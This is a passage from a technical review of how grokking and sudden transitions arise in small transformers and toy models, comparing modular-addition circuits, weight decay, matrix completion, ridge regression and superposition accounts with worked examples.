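The data also determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token reappeared and how reliably it was followed by the same token as before. When repeats made up 10% of tokens, the fitted boundary for forming induction heads was at a reliability of about 37%, and when they made up 1%, it was at about 89%. In the reduced model, a weaker signal delays learning but prevents it only if weight decay is strong enough. Aoyama and colleagues trained their models on only a billion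 tokens, so some of the apparent failures may have been long plateaus, and training for longer would show which.

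## Testing the analogy on grokking in modular addition

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave this delayed generalisation its name after finding it in small transformers that had to complete tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. The transformers received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had to learn the arithmetic from the examples alone.

In the most extreme run, a network trained on half of the division table reached near-perfect accuracy on those examples in under 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to do as well on the other half. For a table that combines permutations of five objects, when the network saw 25–30% of the entries, removing another 1% of the table from the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times as long. Weight decay more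 than halved the amount of data a network needed, compared with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried.

### How a transformer adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network computes its answers. It has one layer, with four attention heads of width 32 and an MLP of 512 neurons. Its input is two numbers followed by an equals sign, and at the equals sign it must output their sum modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

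The network represents numbers as angles. At frequency $k$, the number $n$ has the angle $360° \times kn/113$, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle $k$ times. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the computation goes as follows.

1. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle, which is 156.1° for 60 and 242.1° for 70.
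2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. The cosine is $(-0.914)(-0.468) - (0.405)(-0.884) = 0.786$, which belongs to the angle 38.2°. That is 156.1° plus 242.1°, less one full turn.
3. The output matrices score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 38.2°. The number 17 has exactly this angle, so it scores 1.

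One frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers have almost the same angle as the correct one, 17. At frequency 14, the number 9 is at 41.4° and scores 0.998. But at frequency 35, 9 is nearly opposite 17 and scores −0.990. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 9 about 1.4.

The evidence for this description is good. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores, the network did worse than chance, and when they removed everything else, its test loss fell by 70%. The description of the middle step is less certain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks of this type do not combine the angles before the MLP, so the MLP may do most of the multiplying.

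This network also has the low-rank structure that the reduced model assumes, but mostly outside the attention heads. The map from MLP neurons to output scores is a product of two trained matrices and could have rank 113. Nanda and colleagues found that a rank-10 approximation, with one cosine and one sine for each frequency, leaves a remainder of under 0.55% of the map's norm. In the heads, the query always comes from the equals sign, so each head's attention scores reduce to a list with one number for each token. The task alone therefore limits the part of each QK matrix that matters to rank 1.

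### Two progress measures and three phases

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final network's key frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the output scores keep only the terms at the key frequencies and a constant. It measures how well the network could do with the part of the circuit it has built so far. Excluded loss is the training loss when only the key-frequency terms are removed from the scores. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to depend on the key frequencies even for examples it had memorised.

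The measures divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, which here is also one step.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

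The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and drops sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network gradually builds a circuit that generalises, and that weight decay then removes the memorised answers, which had been making its predictions on unseen sums worse. Test loss drops only during this removal, after most of the circuit is in place. Four other runs went through the same phases. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in all of them, but the later phases came at different times.

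Both measures depend on frequencies that researchers learn from the fully trained network, so researchers can use them to explain a transition afterwards but not to forecast it. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen.

The role of weight decay is also less settled than the three-phase description implies. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularisation, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suggest that instabilities in such runs may regularise the network indirectly. It is also possible that their own networks without weight decay needed much longer than the 40,000 epochs they were trained for.

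### The argument from factorisation

When researchers proposed the four-matrix model of an attention head online, Nanda replied that he broadly accepted its mechanism as a large part of the explanation for the sudden transitions in his grokking work. The proposal didn't apply the mechanism to modular addition in detail, and doing so requires four premises.

1. The network can add correctly only if its embedding, middle layers and output map use the same frequencies.
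2. At the start of training they barely agree on any frequency, so improving one of them hardly lowers the loss.
3. Each part learns faster as the others improve, so the circuit grows slowly and then quickly.
4. This growth causes the sudden drop in test loss.

The algorithm requires the embedding and the output map to use the same frequencies. If the embedding stored angles at frequency 14 and the output map read them at frequency 35, the scores would be useless. But attention may not have to match those frequencies. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, only two of the four heads computed products at a particular frequency, and the other two just made the embeddings larger. The constant-attention networks of Zhong and colleagues add correctly although their QK matrices do nothing.

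The best evidence for mutual reinforcement comes from a network without attention. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on all 529 sums modulo 23. Each neuron started with a mixture of frequencies and ended with one. Its incoming weights then formed a wave of size $\alpha$ and phase $\phi$, and its outgoing weights a wave of size $\beta$ and phase $\psi = 2\phi$.

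One can see why the phases have to match by supposing that each neuron squares its input, as in most of the theory in that paper. Squaring the sum of the two incoming waves produces, among other terms,

$$\alpha^2 \cos\big(w(a+b) + 2\phi\big),$$

where $w$ is $2\pi/23$ times the frequency. The outgoing weights can make full use of this term only if their phase is also $2\phi$. The neuron's useful output is therefore proportional to $\alpha^2\beta\cos(2\phi - \psi)$. Under gradient flow from small weights, $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $\alpha^2$, and $\alpha$ at a rate proportional to $\alpha\beta$. These are essentially the equations of the toy model with three factors, with $\alpha$ counted twice. He and colleagues prove that within each neuron, the frequency that starts largest and best aligned outgrows the others.

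The number of factors depends on the network's design. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights only doubles its output, so $\alpha$ contributes one factor and two factors remain in total. A trainable embedding adds another factor. A matrix with two factors may therefore be the wrong toy model for the transformer, even if the parts reinforce each other.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the output weights in modular-addition networks typically form a visible circle before the embedding settles, which could count against the idea that the parts grow together. In the toy model with balanced factors, both grow at the same rate. But a circle becomes visible only once it is larger than the random weights around it, so if the embedding starts with more noise, its circle could grow just as fast and still appear later. Measuring the size of each key frequency in both matrices,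 instead of judging when each looks organised, would show whether the embedding's circle grows more slowly or only becomes visible later.

One of Nanda's co-authors also reported in the online discussion that growth in the modular-addition network had bumps like those in the low-rank toy model. The proposers had guessed that competition between learned vectors caused the bumps in the toy model. The co-author doubted that this could explain the transformer, because the bumps appeared at every key frequency and it was unclear what would be competing with what. Results from He et al. suggest one possible explanation. A frequency that ends up in the final network still loses to other frequencies inside many individual neurons, so its total strength could dip while those neurons specialise. Tracking one frequency separately in the neurons where it wins and those where it loses could test this.

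### Which part of grokking the toy model describes

The toy model can't explain why generalisation comes so late, even if the parts reinforce each other exactly as it predicts. It compares its product with a complete target matrix, so there are no held-out entries, and it can't fit the training data early and generalise later.

The toy model's growth curve best fits the circuit formation phase. During this phase, the coefficients of the five cosines grow smoothly, and restricted loss, which excludes most of the memorised solution, begins to fall. Nanda and colleagues plot these coefficients but don't compare them with an equation. Fitting the logistic curve and its three-factor counterpart to the coefficients would test the analogy better than comparing loss curves.

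The analogy may fit poorly here. In the reduced model, the signal stays at nearly full strength until the product approaches its target. In the transformer, circuit formation begins after the network has memorised the training examples. With cross-entropy loss, the signal towards the correct answer is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that answer, so memorisation removes most of the signal. The circuit has to form from what remains, while weight decay penalises the weights that store the memorised answers.

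The timing doesn't fit an ordinary escape from a saddle either. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. In the idealised version of Adam described earlier, each weight moves by 0.001 per step, so a product of two small factors gets halfway to a target of 1 in about 700 steps, but circuit formation took 8,000. Their weight decay shrinks a weight that receives no gradient to about 37% of its size every 1,000 steps, so circuit formation lasted about eight such periods. These figures are rough because real gradients change direction, but they suggest that the speed of circuit formation depends more on weight decay than on the slow initial growth of a product.

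Nanda explains the sudden transition in grokking separately from the delay. He argues that a network groks when it has limited data and some regularisation, and is learning a skill it would learn suddenly anyway. His evidence comes from varying the amount of data. With at least 60% of the sums modulo 113, the network generalised immediately, with no gap between training and test loss. With 30–50% it grokked, and with 10% or 20% it still hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. With a modulus of 401, 30% of the sums was enough for immediate generalisation, probably because that is about 48,000 examples, compared with 3,800 for modulus 113.

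Nanda and colleagues found the same division in other tasks. They trained small transformers to add five-digit numbers, to continue repeated sequences, and to pick out the one large number in a list. When every example was new, the training and test losses dropped sharply together. When the transformers trained repeatedly on only 700 additions, or 512 examples of either other task, the two losses separated and the transformers grokked. So the same task can show a sudden drop with or without grokking, depending only on the data. The repeated-sequence task is particularly useful here because it requires the kind of copying that induction heads do.

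A fair test of the factorisation argument would therefore use networks trained on all the data, as He and colleagues did. In that setting, the toy model's loss has a direct counterpart and no memorised solution interferes. The test would shrink the starting weights of each part separately, as proposed earlier for attention heads. If the plateau lengthens as expected from the number of small factors, the toy model explains why the circuit forms suddenly. Explaining the delay in grokking would still require a different model, with separate training and test data.

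### The same sums, different circuits

The reduced model has a fixed target matrix. In modular addition, the network learns its target during training, and similar networks learn different ones. Zhong and colleagues showed this by mixing a transformer's learned attention with constant attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention usually followed the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two inputs' points on a circle. Those with mostly learned attention behaved more like the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles. In wider networks, this change occurred at a larger share of learned attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

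Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect test accuracy had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these solutions mostly unexplained. A toy model whose target is a set of circles would leave out most of their networks.

Among circular networks, the frequencies also differ from run to run, as expected with a prime modulus. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant, modulo 113, turns one frequency into another without changing the addition problem. With the complete data, then, no frequency is easier to learn than any other, and their components in the ideal solution all have the same singular value. The reduced model's most distinctive prediction, that components with larger singular values are learned first, therefore doesn't apply.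 Only the random starting weights can determine which frequencies a network ends up using, which agrees with the proof by He and colleagues.

A composite modulus breaks this symmetry. When *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* trained networks on addition modulo 66, the networks more often learned frequencies that share a factor with 66, which sort the numbers into exact groups. One test of the reduced model would be whether it correctly predicts if networks also learn these frequencies sooner.

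The same paper attributes one abstract procedure to all these circuits. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of neighbouring points on a circle, and several frequencies together single out the right one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the paper's theorem implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer, which scores 4, a lead of more than 0.4 over every wrong one. Nanda and colleagues found a similar number of frequencies, three to five, in their main runs.

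This description doesn't cover how the parts learn, so it neither supports nor contradicts the factorisation argument. But the argument might help to explain a result that the paper leaves open. A network with fixed inputs and one hidden layer learns every possible frequency, while adding a trainable embedding or another hidden layer reduces this to a handful. One possible reason is that a trainable embedding is a factor shared by all the neurons, so a frequency that becomes slightly stronger in the embedding would then grow faster in every neuron. With fixed inputs, each neuron can settle on a frequency independently of the others. If this is the reason, freezing the embedding at its random starting values should bring back many of the missing frequencies.

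Nanda has since written that people often overrate the grokking work and pay too much attention to the particular algorithm and to grokking itself. He thinks the work's main value was to show that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network in detail. Although the network was small and its task unusually clean, he didn't understand everything in it. For example, its embedding contained a sixth frequency, 31, which the later layers hardly used.

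Zhong and colleagues' results suggest where this frequency came from. In a Pizza network, they found that each useful circle had a companion at double the frequency, which helped with pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other. They conjecture that the companions form early and that weight decay later removes most of their influence. Modulo 113, twice 41 is 82, which gives the same circle as 31 traversed in the opposite direction. The leftover frequency, 31, is therefore the companion of 41, one of the five frequencies that the network used. A frequency picked at random from those the network didn't use would have about a one in ten chance of being such a companion, so this could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the network in which the Clock algorithm was first found was also using part of the Pizza algorithm at some point in its training.

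## Simpler models of grokking and how to choose between them

The reduced model of an attention head has no held-out data, so it can't show a delay between fitting the training examples and generalising. Several other small models can, but they differ in which part of learning is slow: arranging the embeddings, replacing one circuit with another, learning new features, shrinking the weights or strengthening a weak feature.

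### Arranging the embeddings

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni et al., 2022) attributes the delay to the embeddings. Its toy model gives each number $i$ a trainable vector $E_i$, adds the vectors of the two numbers and passes the result to an MLP (the "decoder"), which produces the answer. The paper mostly studies ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9.

Suppose the model has learned 6 + 8 but has never seen 5 + 9. If $E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$, the decoder receives the same input for both sums, so it also gets the unseen one right. Two training sums with the same answer push the embeddings towards an equation of this kind, and enough equations force all the vectors onto an evenly spaced line. With only the numbers 0 to 3, the training sums 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 aren't enough, because placing the four numbers at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6 also satisfies their equation. Adding 0 + 2 and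 1 + 1 to the training set leaves even spacing as the only solution.

To predict the delay, Liu and colleagues dropped the decoder and let the embeddings follow gradient flow on the average of

$$|E_i + E_j - E_m - E_n|^2$$

over all pairs of training sums with the same answer. The resulting equations are linear, so each kind of unevenness decays exponentially at its own rate. The slowest rate, $\lambda_3$, depends only on which sums are in the training set, and the line takes a time of order $1/\lambda_3$ to form. When the training set contains less than about 40% of the sums, $\lambda_3$ is usually zero and the line never forms. Above that, more data means a shorter delay. Trained versions of the toy model showed the same threshold and roughly the same trend.

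The evidence from transformers is only qualitative. In a transformer learning addition modulo 53, the embeddings had no visible structure when the network first fitted its training data, and they formed a circle as it generalised. The theory can't predict how fast the network memorises, because it leaves out the decoder. In the full toy model, a fast decoder with slow embeddings only memorised. Grokking occurred at settings between these and the ones where the model generalised promptly, so Liu and colleagues regard it as a result of poor tuning.

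### Competing circuits, ungrokking and semi-grokking

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) consider two circuits that both fit the training data, one that memorises the examples and one that applies a general rule. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small weights, so weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. In their account, a network groks if the generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

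Varma and colleagues' toy model has two fixed lookup tables and learns how strongly to use each. Both tables are right on the training examples, but only one, the generalising table, is right on the test examples. They wrote each strength as a product of two numbers, an idea they took from the paper that proposed the four-matrix model. The first number in each product started at zero, so both strengths did too. The second number started much smaller for the generalising table, which made that table learn more slowly. The model grokked, but the test loss never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and the delay disappeared when both tables learned at the same speed. They built the slow start into the model through the factorisation, so they leave open why generalising circuits develop slowly in real networks. They also give no formula for the delay.

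Their theory makes sharper predictions about the amount of data. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, but a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. At some critical dataset size, the two require equally large weights. Changing the strength of weight decay multiplies the penalty on both by the same factor, so it should not change the critical size.

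Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but networks that had generalised did not. The theory also implies that a network should lose its general rule if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. They observed this "ungrokking" when test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero within a narrow range of dataset sizes. The range was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.

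Near the critical dataset size, a network might keep both circuits and generalise only partly, which is called semi-grokking. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six networks clearly semi-grokked, including one that ended with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the semi-grokked networks might have too with more training.

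The weak point of Varma and colleagues' explanation is that it relies on weight decay, and networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent has some other, weaker bias toward the efficient circuit, but they didn't test this.

### From lazy to rich learning

In a third account, from Kumar and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues, the network first fits its training data in the lazy regime, with features that have barely changed and generalise poorly, and only later moves to the rich regime. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that weight decay can cause or speed up this move, but that Kumar and colleagues stress cases of grokking without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues proved that large starting weights and small weight decay produce such a transition. According to *To Grok Grokking*, however, their proof doesn't establish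 that the final solution generalises.

Kumar and colleagues tested the account by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$, since a larger $\alpha$ should make training lazier. With a squared loss and plain gradient descent, this scaling also makes the weight updates about $\alpha^2$ times larger, so they divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, show that this correction does not work as intended for the usual grokking transformer, trained with cross-entropy and AdamW. AdamW already cancels most of the change in gradient size, so dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ makes the steps smaller. It also weakens weight decay, because common implementations multiply weight decay by the learning rate. With $\alpha = 2$, both fall to a quarter of their previous size. In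 their experiments, larger $\alpha$ delayed generalisation with the correction and sped it up without it. A longer delay at large $\alpha$ is therefore poor evidence of laziness in these transformers.

They also measured the features directly, using the effective rank of the vectors just before the output layer. The rank changed continuously throughout training, with no early period in which the features stayed fixed. This counts against a sudden switch from lazy to rich learning, though a gradual shift from mostly lazy to mostly rich could look similar.

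Layer normalisation, which the reduced model leaves out, greatly affected the delay. The network generalised soonest when layer normalisation was applied to the MLP's input, and did not generalise within 10,000 epochs when it was applied only to the inputs of the queries and keys. A network without layer normalisation seems to memorise partly through the length of the vectors entering the MLP, since before the network generalised, rescaling these vectors to length 1 greatly increased its training loss. These results come from small transformers learning modular addition, so the lazy-to-rich account may still be right for other tasks.

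### Matrix completion

Matrix completion uses the same two factors as the reduced model but hides some of the target's entries:

$$F(U, V) = \sum_{(i,j) \in \Omega} \left( (UV^\top)_{ij} - M^*_{ij} \right)^2,$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of known entries. The known entries are the training data and the hidden entries are the test data, which gives the factorisation the split it was missing.

Boursier and colleagues generated a random 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 and revealed half of its 400 entries. A matrix of this size and rank has 111 degrees of freedom, so 200 entries can be enough to determine it. But $U$ and $V$ had ten columns each, or 400 weights in total, so they could also fit the known entries in many ways that got the hidden entries wrong. The weights started large, as random numbers with variance 1, and the weight decay was $\lambda = 0.001$.

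By about time 1, the product had fitted the known entries, but its singular values were large and its error on the rest of the matrix was high. From about time 100, three of the singular values approached the true values and the rest shrank towards zero. By about time 10,000, the product matched the whole matrix.

The delay depends on weight decay because nothing else moves the weights once the known entries fit. The gradient of $F$ is then zero, and weight decay pulls with size $\lambda$ times each weight. If this pull disturbs a known entry, the gradient of $F$ reappears and restores it. The weights can therefore drift only through settings that still fit the training data, at a speed proportional to $\lambda$, so halving $\lambda$ doubles the time the drift takes. Boursier and colleagues prove, for a broad class of losses in the limit of small $\lambda$, that fitting proceeds as if there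 were no weight decay and the drift then becomes noticeable at times of order $1/\lambda$.

The drift leads to low rank because of the factorisation. Weight decay penalises $\tfrac{1}{2}(\|U\|_F^2 + \|V\|_F^2)$, and the minimum of this penalty for a given product is the product's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Lowering that sum tends to push small singular values to zero.

A two-by-two example shows how this works:

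$$UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

The three ones are known and $x$ is hidden. The only completion of rank 1 has $x = 1$. Suppose the model fits the ones with $U = V$ and happens to leave $x$ at 3. Keeping the known entries fixed while weight decay shrinks the factors gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2\lambda\,\frac{x^2 - 1}{x}, \qquad x(t) = \sqrt{1 + 8e^{-4\lambda t}}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.001$, the hidden entry changes as follows.

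| Time after fitting | 0 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden entry $x$ | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.52 | 1.44 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

The nuclear norm, which is $1 + x$ here, falls from 4 to 2. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, all the times in the table except the first would be ten times longer. Penalising the squared entries of the matrix itself, without factoring it, would lead to $x = 0$, which is wrong.

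These numbers look like a plateau followed by a drop on the logarithmic time axis that researchers commonly use for grokking. There is no plateau on a linear axis, because $x$ moves fastest at the start. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the test loss stayed high for longer than it took to fall, which is a plateau on either axis. A steady drift in the weights could cause such a plateau if the network's predictions changed only when the generalising circuit's scores overtook the memorised ones, but matrix completion has no such threshold.

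Matrix completion also groks from large starting weights, whereas the reduced model needs small ones. When the factors in matrix completion start large enough, they first fit the known entries in a complicated way, and grokking happens later as weight decay shrinks the unwanted parts of their product. If the factors start close to zero, greedy low-rank learning can find a low-rank solution straight away, so weight decay has nothing to correct. The reduced model also uses a product of two thin matrices, but its delay comes from the time the product takes to grow.

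Boursier and colleagues did not test their theory on a transformer. Their theorem also excludes classification tasks that a network can fit perfectly, such as modular addition with cross-entropy, because the weights would grow indefinitely without weight decay.

Penalties other than weight decay can produce the same delay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a penalty of strength $\beta$ needs about $1/(\alpha\beta)$ steps to take effect after the model has fitted its data, where $\alpha$ is now the learning rate. The model generalises if the penalty favours the right kind of solution. For a low-rank matrix trained directly rather than as a product of factors, that means penalising the nuclear norm. Weight decay alone changes the test error abruptly in this case, but the model still doesn't generalise.

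Notsawo and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on addition modulo 97 with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights. The network grokked while the sum of its squared weights increased. A falling weight norm is therefore not a reliable progress measure for grokking in general, even if it works under weight decay.

### Ridge regression and a formula for the delay

*To Grok Grokking* traces the grokking delay in ridge regression to having more weights than training examples. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, 900 independent directions in weight space have no effect on the training error. The random starting values in those directions make predictions on new inputs less accurate. Only weight decay shrinks these values, multiplying them by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient.

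For normally distributed inputs, $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the paper's bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Halving the weight decay doubles the bound for the test error and leaves the one for the training error almost unchanged. Starting every weight at zero would remove the delay, because weight decay would then have no initial weights to remove in the 900 directions. Experiments with two-layer networks showed similar trends, but the paper's main tests don't include a transformer.

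Ridge regression is a poor model of how the transformer's delay depends on the amount of data. Doubling the number of examples from 100 to 200 lowers the bound of 12,000 steps by only about 5%, whereas the time to generalise in Power and colleagues' transformers depended far more strongly on the amount of data.

A formula tested on transformers uses the same mechanism. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that the delay is proportional to

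$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2},$$

where $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights after memorising and after generalising. The rate $\gamma$ at which the weights shrink is $\eta\lambda$ for stochastic gradient descent and at least that for AdamW. If the squared norm shrinks exponentially, this is simply the time it takes to get from the first value to the second. What needs evidence is that weight decay sets the rate, and that the network generalises when its norm reaches the lower value.

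In 293 runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity (a task that depends on a few bits of a long input), the delay varied with weight decay and learning rate much as the formula predicts. In the parity runs the norm rose after memorisation, and there was no delay. The formula also let Truong and colleagues estimate the delay at the moment of memorisation, with an average error of about 35%. Their derivation assumes that the network is nearly linear in its weights once it has fitted the data. They prove a sufficient condition for this, but it requires a width well above 2,000, and their transformers had a width of 128. They argue that the observed exponential shrinkage justifies the assumption anyway.

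The formula is less accurate for another set of runs. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained transformers on 20% of the sums modulo 97 with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, the value for which Truong and colleagues measured a rate of 0.00141. The squared norms fell by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5. With that rate, and if its unspecified constant is 1, the formula predicts delays of about 1,400 to 2,400 steps, but the average delay was 50,800. The small training set probably explains much of the difference, but the formula can account for the amount of data only through its effect on the two norms.

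Manir and Rupa also found that fully connected networks took almost as long, 45,600 steps on average. They describe the settings as matched, although the two kinds of network used different optimisers, learning rates and weight decay. The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, but it shows that a long delay on modular addition doesn't require attention.

### A weak feature that grows slowly

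Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, return to the slow growth of a small product. In their data, each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, one useful input equal to $\varepsilon y$, and $d$ random inputs that have nothing to do with the label. The useful input identifies the label perfectly, but $\varepsilon$ is small. The model is

$$f = u\,v\,(\varepsilon y) + w \cdot z,$$

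where $z$ contains the random inputs and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are trained on a squared loss.

With almost as many random inputs as examples, $w$ quickly finds chance patterns that classify most of the training examples correctly. The useful part, $\theta = \varepsilon uv$, then grows along the same kind of logistic curve as the two-factor model. If there are $n$ examples and no weight decay, the time to reach a chosen test accuracy is approximately

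$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1 - d/n)}\,\ln\frac{(1-\theta_0)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\delta)},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting value of $\theta$ and $\delta$ is the value it needs to reach. With 400 examples, 360 random inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a test accuracy of 95% requires $\delta \approx 0.83$. Starting from $\theta_0 = 0.01$ takes a time of about 3,100, and starting from 0.001 takes about 4,250.

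This is the closest of these models to the original argument from factorisation, because the delay comes from a saddle at $u = v = 0$. The delay occurs without weight decay, and adding weight decay lengthens it by pulling the small product back towards zero. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the time from $\theta_0 = 0.01$ rises to about 3,900, and with $\lambda$ above about 0.00017 the model never reaches 95%.

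Gning and Dohmatob checked the formula in simulations of the same model but not on a transformer. The useful feature is already one of the toy model's inputs, so the model only has to strengthen it, whereas a transformer learning modular addition first has to construct its useful features.

A linear classifier can generalise late without weight decay or a product. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) study a classifier $w \cdot x + b$ whose ideal boundary passes through the origin. The training examples nearest the boundary can pull $b$ away from zero, which shifts the boundary by $|b|/\|w\|$. Late in training, $b$ settles at a constant while $\|w\|$ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the shift requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The weights grow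 throughout the delay, whereas in ridge regression they shrink.

### Measurements that separate the accounts

Ridge regression has no features to learn and no circuit to form, but its training and test losses separate and later meet again just as they do in grokking transformers. A late fall in test loss is therefore not evidence that a circuit has formed. Nanda and colleagues could claim that a circuit had formed because they found it in the weights. To choose between the explanations for the delay, researchers need to change something that affects each model differently.

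| Account | More weight decay | Smaller starting weights | Fewer training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging the embeddings | Not part of the theory | No effect | Longer delay; no generalisation below about 40% of the sums |
| Competing circuits | Shorter delay, same critical dataset size | Longer delay if only the generalising circuit starts smaller | No generalisation below the critical size |
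| Lazy to rich | Shorter delay | Shorter delay | Depends on the model |
| Matrix completion | Shorter delay, in proportion | Shorter delay or none | The drift can end at the wrong matrix |
| Ridge regression | Shorter delay, in proportion | Shorter delay or none | Almost no change in when it generalises |
| Slow growth of a weak feature | Longer delay, then no generalisation | Longer delay | Longer delay; no generalisation with fewer examples than random inputs |

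The effect of weight decay in transformers counts against the weak-feature model as an explanation of the standard modular addition runs. Truong and colleagues and Singh, Misra and Orvieto both found that more weight decay shortened the delay. The training loss also counts against it. In the weak-feature model, the random inputs can't fit the labels exactly, so the training loss drops a second time as the useful feature grows. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the training loss was already low and flat. The weak-feature model might still describe runs without weight decay, such as the million-step run of Power and colleagues.

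Matrix completion should also produce ungrokking, so ungrokking is weaker evidence for competing circuits than it first appears. In the two-by-two example, suppose the model has reached the correct matrix of ones and we then hide the lower-left entry. Setting the whole lower row to zero now fits the remaining data with a nuclear norm of 1.41 instead of 2, so weight decay pulls the model away from the right answer. When $\lambda$ is small, the end point doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as Varma and colleagues also observed. Circuit efficiency may describe this same mechanism in terms of circuits.

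Changing the starting weights would separate the accounts better, if the learning rate and weight decay stay fixed. Another option is to switch off weight decay halfway through the delay. In matrix completion and ridge regression, the test error would stop improving at once, while in the weak-feature model it would improve faster. A transformer trained with cross-entropy would keep changing a little in either case, because its training loss never quite reaches zero. The experiment should therefore compare how fast the key frequencies grow before and after the switch.

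## Modelling how features share too few dimensions

The toy models so far mostly describe how a network learns, but another well-known one describes the representation it has after training. Researchers often assume that a language model represents each feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") as a direction in its residual stream. There are probably far more useful features than dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions.

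Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it with the model

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The input $x$ lists the values of $n$ features, most of them zero. The matrix $W$ compresses $x$ to $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and $W^\top$ expands these back to $n$ numbers. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero to give the output $x'$. The loss sums the squared differences between the features' values in $x'$ and $x$, each multiplied by that feature's importance.

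The product $W^\top W$ uses the same matrix for both factors and has rank at most $m$. In the reduced model of an attention head, the target had low rank and the factors were wide enough to represent it. Here the ideal product is the $n$-by-$n$ identity matrix, whose $n$ singular values all equal 1, so $W^\top W$ cannot match it when $m < n$. Without the ReLU, the model could at best store $m$ directions and lose the rest.

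### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a model has two features and one dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. It stores the number $x_1 - x_2$, so the two features point in opposite directions.

| Input | Stored number | Output without ReLU | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
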